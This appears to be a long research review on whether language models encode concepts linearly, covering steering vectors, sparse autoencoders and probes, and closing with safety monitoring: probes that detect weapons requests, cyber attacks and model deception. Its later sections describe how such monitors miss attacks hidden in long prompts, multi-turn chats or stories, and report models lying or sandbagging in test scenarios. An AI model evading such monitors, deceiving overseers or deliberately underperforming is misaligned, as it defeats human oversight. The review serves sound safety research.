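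*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tests whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are supposed to represent. If a vector for "cake" encodes that concept, decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder should bring out the latent for cake. Shukla tried this for 950 concepts, using four methods of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The right latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, for example, a random list of 20 would include the right one 0.12% of the time. Some methods produced vectors that appeared to match the dictionary, but mostly through latents for formatting and syntax. The vectors with the largest effect on behaviour, which Shukla trained by gradient descent, were nearly at right angles to the latents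 for their concepts.

The test relies on several assumptions: the network encodes the concept as a direction, the steering vector points that way, the dictionary has a correctly described latent for that direction, and the decomposition can detect it. The failure shows that at least one of these is usually false.

There are good reasons to distrust both the dictionary and the decomposition. A latent whose description mentions cake may not be the direction the network uses for cake. Autoencoders also learn to decompose activations, which differ systematically from steering vectors. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this on the same family of models in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They decomposed a vector that steers Gemma 2 2B towards accepting correction, then a vector of zeros, and got almost identical results. The most active latent had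 a strength of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros, because steering vectors are much shorter than activations and the encoder's bias largely determined the result.

Making the vector longer did not solve the problem, because the encoder's bias is there to offset components that all activations share, and subtracting one average activation from another removes those components. A sparse autoencoder also can't assign negative strengths, but a steering vector may work partly by weakening features. Of the latents that were active on either kind of training prompt, 51% were more active on prompts that lacked the behaviour. The decomposition either gives such latents a strength of zero or attributes their effect to other latents that point the opposite way.

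These problems don't explain the right angles, since the angle between two vectors depends on neither the encoder nor their lengths. The cause may be the steering vectors themselves. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers depend only on the first. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 10) then has the same effect on the output, although the vectors are about 84° apart. If the network encodes "cake" along (1, 0), a search for any vector that produces text about cake could just as well return (1, 10). *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes the general point that a vector's effect on the output does not reveal which internal direction encodes the concept.

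Other results suggest that the direction that changes a behaviour can differ from the one that represents the concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* examined vectors that make a model perform a task, and found that for the same concept, the vector from open-ended questions was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions. Vectors from a largely different set of model components represented the concept more consistently across formats.

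But some decompositions do find relevant features. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extracted single "truthful" latents from vectors for sycophancy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, these latents were most active on the correct answer 56.1% of the time, while the model answered 68.8% correctly.

Shukla's result is therefore mainly evidence against treating a steering vector as the network's representation of a concept. It lowers confidence in linearity only a little, because the test could easily have failed even if every concept had a direction. The test would be more informative with a positive control that applied it to vectors built from a latent's own direction plus noise, to measure how often it succeeds when it should.

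### Does unreliable steering show that a concept is not linear?

Steering vectors that fail might be evidence against linearity, even if vectors that work are only weak evidence for it. Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of questions about behaviours and attitudes, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. They computed the vector from the average difference between activations for the two answers. They then added the vector, scaled by a multiplier between −1.5 and 1.5, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour rose with the multiplier.

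The effect varied greatly from question to question. In several sets of questions, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of them. Some of the variation came from the answer format. One vector worked better when the desired answer was labelled "B" and another when it was labelled "A", although the training questions used both labels equally often.

One of the paper's authors took the failures as a sign that the network does not represent those concepts linearly. The author considered this weak evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, but stressed that the conclusion was not rigorous. The paper offers two other explanations. The questions may have been too few or too poor, or one name may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. Steerability was also strongly correlated between the two models (0.77), which the paper describes as a sign that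 steerability depends mostly on the questions. The correlation fits both explanations, but it could also arise if the two models shared a non-linear encoding.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used 36 sets of questions of the same kind to look for patterns that predict the failures. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed the same way and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

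A curved encoding would produce this pattern. On the weekday circle, the step from each day to the next has a different direction, and the seven steps add up to zero, so their average is useless for steering. But linear features can produce it too. Suppose that "agreeable" covers flattery, with direction (2, 0), and politeness, with direction (0, 2), and that each accounts for half of the question pairs. The pairs' differences then point in two directions, and their average is (1, 1), which is 45° from both. The vector mixes the two behaviours, even though each has its own direction. An engineer can use Braun's measures to predict that a vector will be unreliable, but not to determine whether non-linearity is the cause.

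*SteeringControl* (2025) compared five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that success depended on the particular combination of method, model and behaviour. Tan and colleagues used only one method and steered each model at a single layer, so a concept they failed to steer might be steerable with another method or at another layer.

Steering is also the wrong test of the formation claim, because a probe may read a feature perfectly from an activation that later layers don't use. Adding the feature's direction will then have no effect. To show that a concept is not linear in some setting, a researcher needs to show that the best linear probe fails on new texts. If a non-linear probe succeeds on the same texts and fails on control labels, that would show that the information is there in another form.

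### Which successes support which claim

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what interpretability evidence can justify, makes a distinction similar to the one between formation and use. It also describes a limit on what edits can show. Showing that an edit changes how often a model refuses justifies a claim about that edit under the conditions tested, but not about new prompts designed to get around refusal. The table applies both points to the successes of linear tools.

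| Success | Support for the formation claim | Support for the use claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe perfectly fits training texts that number no more than the dimensions | None | None |
| A probe is accurate on new texts from the stated distribution | Strong | None |
| A dictionary reconstructs activations well and its latents have clear descriptions | Weak | None |
| A steering vector changes average behaviour in the intended way | Weak | Weak |
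| Editing a feature along a direction fitted beforehand produces the specific outputs predicted, in varied contexts | Already tested separately | Strong |

A dictionary can provide more than weak support for the claim, one feature at a time. If a single latent tracks a labelled feature on new texts, it is in effect a linear probe trained without the labels, and its accuracy is the same kind of evidence as a probe's.

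Nanda and colleagues' edits to the Othello board are the clearest example of the last kind of success, because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should become legal. A general bias towards certain moves could not have removed nearly all the errors across so many different positions. Ordinary language rarely has rules that determine what a model should write after its "formality" has increased by a given amount. The use claim therefore has much less support there than one would expect from the number of steering vectors that work.

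## What does it cost to assume linearity and never test it?

Assuming linearity without testing it can hurt a researcher's work even if she treats it only as a working assumption. Thin evidence for the use claim need not trouble her, because she never said linearity was true. But she does care whether her tools work, and an untested assumption can keep her from noticing when they fail or from looking for better ones.

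### A tool that finds only what it presupposes

A sparse autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each latent, then applies a rule that sets most of these sums to zero. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that this rule limits which concepts a latent can pick out.

In two common designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent is active whenever its weighted sum exceeds a fixed value. This means it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, which is a straight line if the activation has two numbers. The latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept's activations from all the others. A third design, TopK, keeps only the k largest sums, so whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' sums. The regions where latents are active can therefore have more complicated shapes, but concepts still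 have to differ in their direction from the origin. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every activation, however complex it is.

The circle of weekdays shows that a flat boundary cannot always separate one concept from the others. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around the circle and texts about no particular day lie at its centre. A straight line can separate Tuesday from everything else, but the side of any line that contains the centre also contains at least three days. A ReLU latent that is active for "no particular day" is therefore also active for at least three days.

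Hindupur and colleagues' simplest test was also in two dimensions. They generated clusters of points, one for each concept, so that a line could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those near it. They scored each latent with F1, which is high only if the latent is active on most of a concept's points and few others. On a concept that a line could separate, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect score of 1. On one that no line could separate, they never scored above 0.5, the score of a latent that is active on every point of its concept and twice as many others. TopK did somewhat poorly on both concepts. SpaDE, which the researchers designed for such cases, scored 1 on both. Its latents respond to the distance from a learned landmark, so a latent could be active only in the middle of a circle.

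In another test, the researchers generated five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

The differences between designs also appeared in trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE's best latents matched the ten image classes more closely than those of any other design.

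Hindupur and colleagues point out that a concept may have its own direction and still not be separable by a flat boundary, which is another reason a dictionary can miss a linear feature. A ReLU autoencoder returns a list of directions whatever the network does, so the list cannot show that the network represents concepts only as directions.

The researchers could see what ReLU missed because they had placed the clusters themselves. In a language model, gaps in a dictionary could have other causes. In his July 2024 notes for Anthropic, Olah wrote that a dictionary of 13 million features seemed to cover only a small part of what the model represented. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops there. He suggested that the vast majority of features may be too rare for current methods to find, and compared them to dark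 matter. He may be right, but non-linear encodings would also leave gaps, and a researcher who assumes linearity will attribute every gap to rarity.

Assuming linearity can even change whether a dictionary counts as successful. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts methods that treat concepts as directions with methods that treat them as points. If concepts are directions, a dictionary has captured the weekday circle when a group of its directions spans the plane containing the circle. If they are points, the dictionary must have landmarks around the circle that reproduce its shape.

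An instrumentalist can fairly answer that every tool relies on assumptions. SpaDE assumes that different concepts lie far apart, and it can split one concept into several pieces. Hindupur and colleagues tested it only on mutually exclusive concepts and don't claim it is the best design for every purpose. Giving up linearity would therefore replace one blind spot with another. The instrumentalist can still find out where the blind spots matter by running two designs with different assumptions on the same activations and examining the concepts that only one of them finds.

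### Better tools that nobody looks for

A linear tool's score doesn't reveal how much better another tool would have done. Hewitt and Manning's grammar probe is a good example, because other researchers did try an alternative. The original probe multiplies each word's activation by a matrix B and uses the distance D between the resulting vectors to reconstruct the sentence's grammatical tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix but bent the distance:

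new distance = √(2 − 2 × exp(−D² / 2σ²)),

where σ is a constant. This is the radial-basis-function, or RBF, version of the probe. It has exactly as many learned parameters as the linear one, so it can't win just by being larger.

They tested both probes on the final layer of multilingual BERT, an early language model from Google. The table gives the percentage of links between words that each probe recovered, with a polynomial version of the probe for comparison.

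| Language | Linear | Polynomial | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 55.3 | 61.7 |

The RBF probe was significantly better than the linear one in all six languages. Non-linearity alone doesn't explain this, since the polynomial probe beat the linear one in only two languages and a sigmoid probe beat it in none. White and colleagues suspect that the RBF probe works well because it resembles the formula BERT's attention uses to compare words. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its grammatical knowledge non-linearly. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and also found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one on BERT.

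The formula supports a narrower conclusion, though, because the new distance always rises with D. With σ = 1, distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.89, 1.32 and 1.41. For any matrix B, the linear and RBF probes therefore rank all pairs of words in the same order. The method that turns distances into a tree joins words by the shortest available links, so its result depends only on that order. A linear probe that used the RBF probe's matrix would therefore recover the same trees.

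The gain must then come from training, which led the RBF probe to a better matrix. As White and colleagues note, the RBF probe's curve flattens, so it is less sensitive to words that are far apart in the tree and mostly fits the close ones. Close words matter most for recovering links. When they instead measured how well each probe ranked all the distances in a sentence, the RBF version was the best of the four in only two languages. Their result is good evidence that more grammar can be recovered from BERT with a linear map than the original probe showed, but it is poor evidence that the encoding is non-linear.

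It still shows why someone should test a nonlinear alternative. A researcher who had only the linear score for English, 58%, might have taken it as the limit of what BERT encodes. In other cases, the shape of the encoding itself matters. Wurgaft and colleagues got more natural outputs from Llama when they steered it along curves than when they steered it along straight lines.

The instrumentalist sensibly starts with the simplest method and adds complexity only when it fails. A linear probe that is right 99% of the time leaves a non-linear one very little room to improve. But a score of 58% could reflect a failure of the probe or a limit of the activations, and she can't tell which without a comparison. Lee and colleagues make the general point that researchers who haven't tried a non-linear alternative can't rule out that it would give stronger or more informative results. The alternative's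 power does need some limit, since Sutter and colleagues' largest maps could match an algorithm even to a random network. One option is to give the non-linear probe the same number of parameters as the linear one, as White and colleagues did.

### Evidence borrowed from another setting

Researchers often justify a linear method by citing a result about a different feature, layer or model. Lee and colleagues ask what would happen to such work if the hypothesis were false in the setting where it was used. They distinguish theoretical results that follow from the hypothesis, which would no longer hold there, from experiments that only used it to choose a method. Those experiments would still be valid observations about particular models and datasets, but there would be less reason to choose the method.

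Suppose a team adds an honesty vector at a middle layer of a chat model and cites Park and colleagues' theorem as the reason to expect it to work. If the model then answers the team's questions more honestly, that result stands whether or not the theorem applies. But the theorem is about pairs of words at the last layer, so it gives no reason to expect the same effect on other questions or in other models, and the team can't explain when the effect will recur.

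Borrowing evidence of linearity from one feature to justify assuming it for another can fail even within the same model. Lee and colleagues recount that researchers could capture the relation between a country and its capital with a linear map, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive, although the models had learned both relations well. Someone who cited the success with capitals to justify a linear edit of chief executives would have been wrong, even with the same model and method and a closely related kind of fact.

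The wording of results makes such borrowing easier. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each with what its method could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Papers often described a probe's result with a verb, such as "encodes", that suggests the model uses the information. The study was a pilot, and the researchers caution that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field. But a reader who takes "encodes" literally will cite the paper as evidence that the model uses the information, which the paper never tested.

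An instrumentalist doesn't need to cite the linear representation hypothesis. She can say that she tried a linear method because it was easy, and report how well it worked. That is a complete defence, and she loses only the appearance of theoretical support. If she wants real support, she can fit a probe to labelled texts at the layer where she plans to work.

### Many methods resting on one assumption

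A mistaken assumption does more damage when a whole field shares it. Suppose ten methods each have a 10% chance of depending on a false assumption. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their assumptions are independent, but one in ten if they all depend on the same one. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but with a shared assumption either all ten methods fail or none do.

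Interpretability is somewhat closer to the second case. Most of the papers Lee and colleagues counted appeared in 2025, a year after Olah warned that a failure of addition or scaling would send the field "back to the drawing board". Such a failure would cast doubt on much of the work that explains computations as interactions between features.

The instrumentalist can reply that such a complete failure is unlikely. If honesty turned out not to be linear in Llama, the Othello model's board would still be linear on the tested games, and probes that work on new texts would still work on texts of that kind. General theories of how networks compute are therefore much more at risk than tools that researchers have measured one by one. Researchers can reduce the risk without settling the whole hypothesis. Each test of one feature in one setting gives them a chance to find a failure before they build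 further on the assumption there.

### Usefulness against simpler baselines

Instrumentalists decide whether to give up a tool by asking whether it does something useful that a simpler method can't. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this test to sparse autoencoders. Lewis Smith had already questioned the strong form of the hypothesis. The team reasoned that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, but that if dictionaries were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that wasn't easy before.

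The team chose to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. It trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question. The team expected dictionaries to do better on the new examples because a detector built from a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses every number in the activation.

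It found the opposite:

- An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new examples.
- A detector based on a single latent couldn't fit even the training data.
- Detectors based on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but they were distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation also did significantly worse on the new examples, so the dictionary had probably discarded relevant information.

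Dictionaries did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests. Removing these differences may have helped the linear probe too, which would slightly bias the comparison against dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that simple methods can also find such flaws in a dataset. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results for dictionaries repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

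The DeepMind team lowered the priority of its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It said its own result alone would not have justified this decision, but other groups had found similar problems with steering and with removing knowledge from models. It still considered dictionaries useful for exploring mysterious behaviour, and did not advise everyone to stop working on them. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* argues that researchers who dismiss the method altogether have overcorrected.

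This episode is the best evidence that an instrumentalist can change tools without settling what is true. The team lowered its expectations of a tool that depends on the whole additive formula and recommended one that needs only a single readable direction. But both tools are linear, so the comparison could not have shown that a non-linear one was better. The team also didn't learn why the dictionary failed. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the probe was combining many others, or it may have such a concept that the dictionary missed.

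### Scores or understanding

The same team later turned this standard into a general programme, which Neel Nanda announced in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems that matter directly for the safe development of advanced AI. The team would measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be measured today. The paper recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and designing new ones only after those have failed.

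*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that understanding a model and improving a score are different goals, and that the score tends to take priority. Research that looks inside a model is slow and expensive. If it has to beat methods that ignore the model's insides, projects will survive because they beat the baseline, whether or not they explain how the model works. The essay's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace them to particular parts of the activation, and they may mention thoughts that the activation doesn't encode. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that people can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples.

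The weekday circle suggests how the objection applies to linearity. A linear probe would detect mentions of Tuesday well, so a researcher who needed only that would have no reason to look for the circle that the model uses to calculate.

Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations of what is happening inside the model that would also lead to success on the proxy but failure on the goal. The DeepMind team's unseen jailbreaks partly met this standard, since they exposed a weakness that the original test had hidden. The critics are right that a score can't replace understanding, but they don't offer another way to notice that a supposed explanation is wrong.

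Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that an explanation in this field must be about the network itself, not the larger system built around it. It must refer to things that really exist in the network, describe step by step how they cause the output, and be falsifiable. They contrast this with rules of thumb that help someone predict a model's behavior without describing what is in the model. They note that someone who doesn't believe the things a theory refers to exist may be able to offer only rules of thumb.

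They also require an explanation to do more than predict the output correctly. An explanation is faithful, in their sense, to the extent that each of its intermediate steps matches the network's own. For example, one could explain the Othello model's moves by saying that it tracks black and white stones, or that it tracks "mine" and "yours". Both explanations might predict every legal move correctly, but only the second matches the model's intermediate activations.

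On this view, a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are linear and that few are active at once, and it is especially easy to commit to a wrong theory when she thinks she has none. An instrumentalist can object that a researcher can use a theory without believing it. She can, but the dictionary will still describe the network as a sum of directions. She makes an empirical claim if she presents that description as an explanation of the network, but not if she uses it only to detect harmful requests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't deny that such work is useful, and they accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose.

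### Which costs a test would remove

Testing linearity would not remove every problem, because any tool has blind spots and any assumption that a field shares can fail for many people at once. Both problems would remain if everyone adopted SpaDE's assumption about distances instead. Researchers can't work without assumptions, but they can look for the blind spots in their tools, and the field can use methods that rest on different assumptions.

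Unlike the other problems, missing a better tool and relying on evidence from other settings come from leaving the assumption untested. They are also fairly easy to avoid in a single setting. A researcher who already has labelled activations for a linear probe can fit a small non-linear probe to the same data, then test both probes on new texts and on control labels. If they do equally well, she can keep the linear probe, now with evidence from her own setting. If the non-linear probe does better, she should still check whether a linear probe trained differently would do as well, as the RBF result shows.

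The pragmatic programme would need only a small change to include this test. It already compares new tools with simpler ones, but comparing linear tools with each other can't show how much is lost by assuming linearity. Little was lost when the DeepMind team's linear probe detected nearly every harmful request. The loss may be much larger where linear tools do badly, and a non-linear baseline is worth the extra work in those cases. The baseline matters even more when researchers want to treat a linear tool's failure to find something as evidence that it is absent.

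## Which safety arguments can rest on a measured track record alone?

A safety argument is reasoning from evidence to the conclusion that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Some of these arguments now include probes. We can test whether an argument depends on the linear representation hypothesis by supposing that the hypothesis is false and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

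Suppose that a developer uses a linear probe to flag deceptive transcripts, as one monitor among several. Its argument might be:

1. In tests, the probe missed few deceptive transcripts and flagged few honest ones.
2. The test transcripts resemble those the system will produce in use.
3. The other safeguards catch enough of what the probe misses to make the remaining risk acceptable.
4. The system is therefore acceptably safe in this use.

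None of these premises is about how the network encodes deception. If the developer learned that the network encodes it along a curve, or that the probe responds to a mixture of unrelated cues, the measured error rates would stay the same and the argument would still hold. It would work equally well for a non-linear probe or for a language model that reads the transcripts. The argument requires accurate error rates, measured on data similar to the data encountered in use. It doesn't treat the absence of a flag as proof that the model is honest, which would require much more.

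### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the probe catches all 300 deceptive transcripts in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would do so with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher miss rate would make this result even less likely. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, a test with no misses on n examples bounds the miss rate at 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples. One miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

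The calculation assumes that the examples are independent. If the 300 transcripts are 10 scenarios reworded 30 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 10 examples, and 10 clean results only bound the miss rate at 26%.

False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 is bad, and the probe catches 99% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 10 million transcripts, the probe catches 99 of the 100 bad ones but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged transcript in a thousand is bad.

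Such a probe can still be useful, because a flagged transcript is about 99 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. If a second monitor with the same error rates checks only the flagged transcripts, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, about 98 real alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so about 9% of the remaining alarms are real. The second monitor adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the probe.

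The false-alarm rate is also easier to measure than the miss rate. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a sample of it gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. But someone would have to read about 30 million randomly chosen transcripts to find 300 bad ones. Developers therefore construct bad examples or pay people to produce them, and the measured miss rate applies to real traffic only if those examples are realistic.

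### A linear probe guarding Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the text. The system then averages the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe.

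The researchers first tested a probe on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. They trained the probe on labels from another classifier and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges written by people who were trying to get past the safeguards and had not contributed to the training data. A language model used a rubric to judge whether each reply was harmful. The researchers set every classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

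About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It nearly matched the Haiku classifier and beat a text classifier about a third the size of Haiku, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the Haiku classifier's score with the probe's worked better than averaging it with the smaller classifier's. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's were. This is the kind of evidence the third premise needs, because a monitor adds most when it catches attacks that the others miss.

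From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic ran the complete system on real traffic in a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or 5,000 of every 10 million exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, as in the example above, only 100 of those 10 million would be harmful, so at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

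People also made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. Attackers learn from their failures, so the attempts are not independent and the result does not imply a miss rate of one in 198,000. The result also depends on who is trying. In tests of an earlier version, nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a method that worked on all the target questions, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

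### Probes for Gemini, and the effect of length

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and tested them on several kinds of data. Security experts curated and labelled short attacks, along with harmless security questions that resemble them. The researchers made long attacks by inserting harmful requests into prompts filled with code. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as stories, and automatically checked that the model's responses were still harmful. They compared the probes with a text-based monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read and classified each request.

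The table gives error rates in percent for a linear probe, for the probe the researchers selected for further work, and for the text-based monitor.

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short coding requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, short security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False alarms, long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
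| Misses, attacks in long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Misses, attacks disguised as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

A developer who had tested the linear probe only on short attacks would have reported a miss rate of 14%. The same probe missed almost every attack in long prompts, probably because it averaged its scores over all the tokens. Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, and that every harmless token scores −1. The average is 5 for the request alone, but almost exactly −1 when the request is placed among 900,000 tokens of harmless code.

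Kramár and colleagues also tried taking the peak of a moving average of the linear scores. This missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long prompts, so a weighted sum could still detect them within a stretch of the prompt. But it raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long prompts and on 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. Longer prompts are more likely to cause false alarms when they are flagged based on their highest score. If one token in a million gets a misleadingly high score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

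Only a test on long prompts revealed the problem. It came from how the probe combined its scores, so evidence that the feature was linear at each token would not have prevented it.

The selected probe is nonlinear. It passes each activation through a small neural network, averages the results over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Its weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.18% for the linear probe, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of requests for which the probe's scores were least certain, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

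These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The researchers chose a probe by its error rates, and when they replaced a linear design with a non-linear one, the rest of the safety argument could stay the same. This kind of argument therefore depends little on the linear representation hypothesis.

### Tests that stand in for deception

People can write realistic requests for help with a cyber attack, because real requests also come from people. Realistic examples of a model deceiving its developers are harder to produce. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. In one of their scenarios, the model acts as a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use.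 If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

Other researchers have since tested how well probes trained on one kind of deception detect other kinds. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

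*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B using Apollo's role-play examples. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 in two tests based on the insider-trading scenario, but only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar drop in four larger models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used small neural networks as probes, not strictly linear ones. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probes averaged 0.99 on new examples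 of this kind but 0.67 on other kinds of lie. When a model gave a different answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

More training data improved the probes' score on familiar lies but tended to lower it slightly on new ones. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to detect the instruction to lie. A developer who looked only at the score of 0.99 on familiar lies would have concluded that the extra data was helping.

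Access to activations helped detect the familiar lies. With 3,000 training examples, probes without access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90, while probes that also used one hidden layer scored 0.98. But the text-based probes received only a compressed count of the words in the question and reply. A capable language model reading the full transcript would be a stronger baseline, so this comparison doesn't establish that probes detect lies better than text-based monitors in general.

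The labels may be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model that lies in the trading scenario may be trying to mislead someone, or it may be playing the dishonest character that the prompt seems to call for. To support a label, a researcher needs evidence about what the model believes and is trying to achieve.

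Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it claimed this so persistently that they considered it more accurate to say that its beliefs had changed than that it was lying. In another test, Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer to a dangerous question but then told the user that it had done so on purpose. A test that recorded only the chosen answer would have labelled this deception.

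Many test prompts also look artificial. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like real use. It classified every prompt in an insider-trading dataset as a test, along with 94% of those in a sandbagging dataset and 81% in a role-play dataset, but only 37% in a dataset of short, more realistic situations. These percentages are rough, because the probe's AUROC was only 0.816 on the data used to select it. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that conversations with deceptive actions tended to look more like tests than honest ones did. If that pattern is real, a deception probe could score well by detecting artificial prompts, and then fail on deception in ordinary use.

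The 300 clean results on role-played deception show that the probe rarely misses it, but they give no bound on how often the probe would miss a model that was really trying to deceive its developers.

### What would justify going beyond the tests?

A developer who applies a detector to cases unlike its tests needs a reason to expect that whatever the detector responds to will also be present in those cases. For deception, Smith and colleagues hold that this requires some consistent mechanism to operate whenever the model deceives. As an extreme counterexample, they describe a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of the replies might be deceptive, but nothing inside the model would distinguish them from the others, so a detector trained on the known deceptive replies could not recognise the rest.

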